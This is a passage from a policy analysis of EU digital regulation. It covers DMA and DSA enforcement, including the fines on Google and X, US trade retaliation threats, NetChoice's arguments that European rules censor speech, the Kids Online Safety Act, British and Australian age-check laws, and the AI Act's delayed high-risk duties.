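Some of the better evidence for the law concerns browsers. The DMA requires Apple and Google to offer phone users a choice of browser, and the small browser company Aloha reported 250% more new EU users in the first month. Balestrini, Serrano i Sorroca and Arjomandi (2026), in *Implementing the Digital Markets Act*, cite this figure but caution that nobody has yet established the cause of the increase. Apple supported their work. They also cite the Commission's count of more than 100 requests from other companies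 for access to Apple's features and more than 50 for access to Alphabet's. These requests indicate demand, but they don't show that consumers have received better products.

Critics with opposite politics agree that competition has changed little. ECIPE's director, Matthias Bauer, says that neither competition nor market entry by new companies has improved meaningfully. The digital rights network EDRi, in *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), blames weak enforcement and political interference by the Commission. Disappointing results can support either repeal or tougher enforcement, depending on whether the duties are at fault or companies have yet to comply with them properly.

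### Fines and the threat of a trade case

The Commission issued the first DMA fines in April 2025, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. That July, nine business groups wrote to Trump, urging him to obtain "meaningful commitments" on digital rules in his trade talks with the EU (NFTC, 2025). Four of the six groups that had joined NetChoice in writing to Biden signed the letter, but NetChoice did not. It also did not sign the National Taxpayers Union's coalition letter of March 2026, which asked Trump to use "all available tools" against the EU's actions.

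USTR was already making its own threats, warning in December 2025 that American law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services (MacRumors, *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement*, 2025). By April 2026 the two sides were in talks, and ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) recommends a Section 301 investigation of the DMA if they fail. Greer, the trade representative, sounded less eager, saying he did not want such a case to produce "tariffs just for tariffs' sake" (The Korea Times, 2026).

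Foo (2026) reported on 21 July 2026, in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to open trade investigations. Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results, and €430 million was for restricting how app developers direct customers to cheaper offers outside its Play store.

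The fine was well under 1% of Alphabet's annual revenue, compared with a legal maximum of 10%. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply and said that the company's proposed changes to search were already "substantial progress". In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer nonetheless complained that the EU's various fines on Google added up to more than 2% of the EU budget and said that real dialogue required "a ceasefire".

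On 24 July Trump posted what he called formal notice of an immediate trade investigation. Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026) quotes him describing its subject as the practice of "ROBBING" American companies. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) also covered the announcement. However, only USTR can open a Section 301 case, and by early December it did not appear to have published a notice opening one. NetChoice seems to have made no public comment on the fine or the investigation, although Google is one of its members.

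Meanwhile, the administration used its existing tariffs as leverage. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, quoted a Politico report from October that Washington had again warned the EU it would not lower tariffs on steel and various other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA.

USTR proposed new Section 301 tariffs on EU goods on 25 November because it had investigated 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity and found their practices unreasonable (USTR, 2026). In *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 冯 (2026) reports a proposed EU rate of 15%, the same as the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal. USTR plans a hearing on 25 January 2027. The legal case for these tariffs does not depend on the DMA, but American negotiators could still offer to lower them in return for softer DMA enforcement.

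## The Digital Services Act and the AI Act: European law as a warning to American lawmakers

NetChoice treats the Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly as a lesson for Congress. It argues that the law leads platforms to suppress lawful speech and that American online-safety bills would do the same. The European Commission's first fine under the DSA gives this argument little support, but TikTok's internal documents and evidence from Britain support it better. NetChoice has said almost nothing about the AI Act.

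### From Brussels to the Kids Online Safety Act

The fullest version of the argument is NetChoice's *Europe’s Online Censorship Experiment Is a Wake-Up Call for America*. The article is undated but precedes the Commission's December 2025 decision on Elon Musk's social network X. It probably dates from April 2025, when newspapers reported that the EU was preparing a large fine and X issued a protest much like the one NetChoice quotes. The argument has four steps:

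1. The DSA combines vague duties with very large fines.
2. Platforms therefore "over-censor", removing lawful posts to avoid punishment.
3. The EU collects the fines, so it has a financial reason to pursue American companies.
4. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress, also combines broad duties with harsh penalties, so it would silence lawful speech in America.

The incentive in the second step is real. A platform that leaves illegal posts up risks a fine, while one that deletes a lawful post usually risks only annoying the user. The DSA's rules on explanations and appeals weaken this incentive a little. NetChoice gives no example of a lawful post that a platform removed because of the DSA, and no estimate of how many there are.

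The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in 2025, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors when designing features such as recommendation feeds. The harms include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and sexual exploitation. This "duty of care" would cover harms that a reasonable person would have foreseen and that the feature helped to cause.

Congress has not passed the Kids Online Safety Act. In June 2026 the House voted 267–117 for its own package without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not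 agreed on a compromise. In November some senators hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass child-safety legislation, but *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a different measure, which would help victims of sexual exploitation sue platforms. If the Kids Online Safety Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

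NetChoice's comparison is strongest for the DSA's rules on "systemic" risks. Both laws tell a company to reduce harm without specifying exactly how. A platform that cannot reliably tell posts that encourage eating disorders from posts that help people recover might stop recommending either kind to teenagers.

But the American bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, is narrower. It concerns minors and the design of features, and the 2025 text does not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for something. American courts would also test it against the First Amendment, which NetChoice has used to block several state laws. In a statement to the House Judiciary Committee, NetChoice (2026) listed the bill among several it considers threats to free speech, and called bills that ban lawful content or turn companies into state censors "wildly unconstitutional". If NetChoice is right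 that such bills are unconstitutional, American courts would protect speech in a way that its comparison with Europe leaves out, although platforms might remove a good deal of speech before a court ruled.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. It had opened the case two years earlier and based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Pingen (2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*) notes that all the breaches involved transparency duties.

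The first concerned X's blue checkmarks. Users had learned to read them as a sign of verified identity, but X began selling them without properly checking who the buyers were, which helped impersonators and scammers. The second concerned X's public archive of advertisements, which did not show what an advertisement contained or who had paid for it. X also prohibited researchers from automatically collecting public posts and made its official process for getting the same data cumbersome.

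X could have fixed all three of these breaches without removing any users' posts. NetChoice had correctly expected the case to involve transparency and verification, but it also expected it to involve content moderation. It wrote that all these issues "boil down to not aligning with Europe's strict speech controls".

The size of X's fine also fits poorly with NetChoice's claim that the EU might be "reaping billions in fines". Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenue of Musk's other businesses. The fine is less than a thousandth of the EU's annual budget. The EU has collected far more from American companies in competition cases, but a regulator seeking money could have fined X much more.

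NetChoice appears to have published no comment on the fine, and its statement to the Judiciary Committee two months later did not mention it. NetChoice is connected to X through xAI, Musk's AI business, which took over X in March 2025 and which NetChoice described as a member in July 2026.

### Whether the fine is censorship

Daphne Keller (2025), a specialist in platform law at Stanford, argues in *The EU's Fine Against X is Not About Speech or 'Censorship'* that the rules X broke resemble American laws and proposals. A company that falsely claims to have verified its users might also violate American consumer protection law. A bipartisan bill reintroduced in Congress in 2023 would have given researchers similar access to public data.

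Keller expects that an American version of the advertising archive would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, noting that two federal appeals courts upheld more demanding disclosure rules in Texas and Florida. This is the weakest part of her case because NetChoice had challenged both laws, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court judgments and ordered a fuller analysis. Another appeals court sided with X that year against a California law that made platforms report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. NetChoice could therefore reasonably argue that forcing X to publish an archive violates X's own rights, but that is a different complaint from the claim that Europe silences X's users.

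The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* traces the dispute to two legal traditions. The US Constitution protects free speech from the government, not from private companies, and NetChoice relies on this protection to argue that a platform's choices about what to publish are protected expression. European law also protects users' rights against powerful companies. A rule that makes a platform justify deleting a post looks like state interference in the American tradition and like a protection for speech in the European one.

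Keller defended only this decision. When she wrote, the Commission was still investigating X's handling of illegal content and its Community Notes, which are user-written fact-checks. She acknowledged that the illegal content investigation would involve some speech, such as hate speech, that is lawful in America but not in the EU. A fine in that investigation would fit NetChoice's description much better.

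### How European rules reach American users

The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority makes a broader argument that does not depend on why the Commission fined X. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report based on documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies, argues that platforms use one set of content rules worldwide, so if the Commission gets a company to tighten those rules, they also restrict what Americans can post. The staff argue that separate rules for each country would be expensive, require platforms to track users' locations, and fail when users disguise their location with a VPN.

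Their best evidence comes from TikTok, which began editing its worldwide guidelines in 2023. An internal summary from March 2024 described the changes as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules restricted "marginalizing speech" and "misinformation that undermines public trust", among other things. These categories could easily include lawful political opinions.

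Other evidence in the committee's report is less convincing. The report quotes the Commission as recommending "continuous review of [global] community guidelines" at a 2025 workshop, but the committee's staff added the word "global". Several of the examples about Covid-19 vaccines predate August 2023, when the largest platforms first had to comply with the DSA. These examples do not show what the DSA does, though they may show the Commission informally pressuring companies.

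The report also describes a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of the DSA, sent to Musk in August 2024, before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton warned that he might use the DSA if the effects of American speech spilled over into Europe. The interview went ahead, the Commission distanced itself from the letter, and Breton resigned the next month. His threat still shows how an official can abuse an open-ended law.

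NetChoice endorsed an earlier report by the committee, from July 2025. NetChoice's *House Judiciary Exposes Global Censorship Threat* argued that DSA fines compel "self-censorship on a global scale" and that "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators approve to report illegal content, "dictate content removal". The second claim is an exaggeration, because platforms must deal with these organisations' reports first but still decide whether to remove anything.

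A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society replies that the DSA applies only to services offered in the EU and does not require platforms to change what Americans see. Large platforms can, and usually do, block material only in the countries where it is illegal. The post concedes that companies often prefer a single worldwide rule because it is cheaper, and that Europe may now export more speech rules than America does. It attributes this to business decisions and market forces.

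The two sides disagree more about who is responsible than about what happens. TikTok may have been able to change its rules only in Europe, but the internal summary suggests that it would not have changed its worldwide rules this way without the DSA. That supports a weaker version of NetChoice's claim, in which the law can affect American speech without applying in America. To find out how much speech was affected, researchers would have to compare the posts TikTok removed outside Europe before and after the change.

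In February 2026, NetChoice called on Congress to "take action now" against European and British laws that it said governments were using as "bludgeons" against American companies and speech. It had used nearly the same words in *House Judiciary Hearing Rightly Confronts Growing European Online Censorship of Americans*, apparently for a hearing in September 2025. Its only specific request was that American legislators reject similar bills. *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction*, a response to that hearing from the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge, argued that foreign speech protections were stronger than critics claimed and that Congress was neglecting threats to speech at home.

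### The court challenge

Musk challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to 杨's *美国政府支持马斯克，寻求加入X与欧盟1.2亿欧元罚款诉讼，指责欧盟监管越权*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. X's companies and Musk have separate cases, and on 24 September the US government applied to join both in support of annulling the decision (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026)).

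Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's civil division, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that neither exist nor operate in its territory. X operates in the EU, so he presumably meant the Commission's attempt to hold X's American parent company and Musk liable too. This jurisdictional argument could succeed even if the fine had nothing to do with speech.

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and was ready to defend its decision in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court might not let the United States take part. During Trump's first term, the US government tried and failed to join Apple's case over a €13 billion Irish tax bill.

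### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act, whose child-protection rules took effect on 25 July 2025, gives NetChoice better examples of platforms restricting too much. NetChoice's *Censoring Testimony, Hiding Protest* reports that Reddit put forums about menstruation and quitting smoking behind age checks, and that a rape survivor's testimony to a parliamentary inquiry was also put behind an age check.

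The Act requires strict age checks for pornography and for content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Advice on quitting smoking is none of these, so Reddit seems to have restricted more than the law required, as NetChoice's theory predicts. However, NetChoice is wrong that users had to upload government ID to read these forums, because Reddit also accepted a selfie.

NetChoice's evidence about privacy is mixed. It blames age checks for leaks at Discord, a chat service, and Tea, a dating-safety app for women. Discord's leak included ID photos users had sent to prove their age, which is the danger NetChoice describes. But Tea is an American app that had collected ID to keep men out, and its leak was unrelated to British law.

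NetChoice's *The Online Safety Act Treats Free Speech Like a Toxin* compares the British law with the Kids Online Safety Act. The 2025 text of the American bill does not require age verification, although some platforms might introduce it to reduce their legal risk. The British experience is more relevant to the American state laws that require age checks, many of which NetChoice is fighting in court.

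NetChoice also condemned Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which took effect in December 2025. According to Kennedys' *Australia’s Social Media Ban for under 16s (APAC)*, the law covers ten platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. One of the ten, the streaming service Kick, is Australian. NetChoice objected on grounds of free speech, privacy and parents' rights, not discrimination against American companies.

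NetChoice complains in *Australia’s Social Media Ban is a Betrayal of Free Speech* that parents cannot decide whether a 15-year-old may "join Facebook or watch a documentary on YouTube". It is right about Facebook, since the law has no exception for parental consent. But a 15-year-old can still watch YouTube without an account.

NetChoice's *Protecting & Respecting Our Youth in the Digital Age* cites a warning from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that bans could push children towards less regulated services. NetChoice claims that UNICEF's position "mirrors" its own programme of policing, education and help for parents. However, UNICEF also wants regulation to prevent harm, and NetChoice has spent years fighting most such regulation. The Australian example also matters in Washington, where Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman, was still trying in October 2026 to add a minimum age for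 social media to a compromise bill.

### The AI Act

NetChoice appears to have published no statement devoted to the AI Act. Its main concern in AI policy is American state law. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, NetChoice (2026) objected to a "patchwork" of state rules and noted that it had praised the White House's AI Action Plan for its "regulatory humility", but it did not mention Europe.

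Other lobby groups have been more direct, urging the Trump administration in a letter of 12 March 2025 to oppose foreign AI rules and calling the EU's rules "highly prescriptive and overarching". Stieffatre's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations* names CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce among the signatories. It is unclear whether NetChoice signed.

NetChoice's reasons for opposing state AI laws only partly apply to the AI Act. The Act sets one body of rules for 27 countries, so the objection to a patchwork of laws doesn't apply. NetChoice also asked the FTC to make businesses that offer AI products to the public responsible for informing consumers, and to have model developers give those businesses technical documentation. The AI Act divides responsibility similarly, although it gives developers other duties too. NetChoice's objection to subjective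 standards is more relevant, because regulators will have to judge what counts as a "systemic" risk.

Critics who use the Act as a warning will also have to wait for much of the evidence. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Until then, claims about what these duties cost American companies are mostly forecasts. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so critics could already measure their cost.
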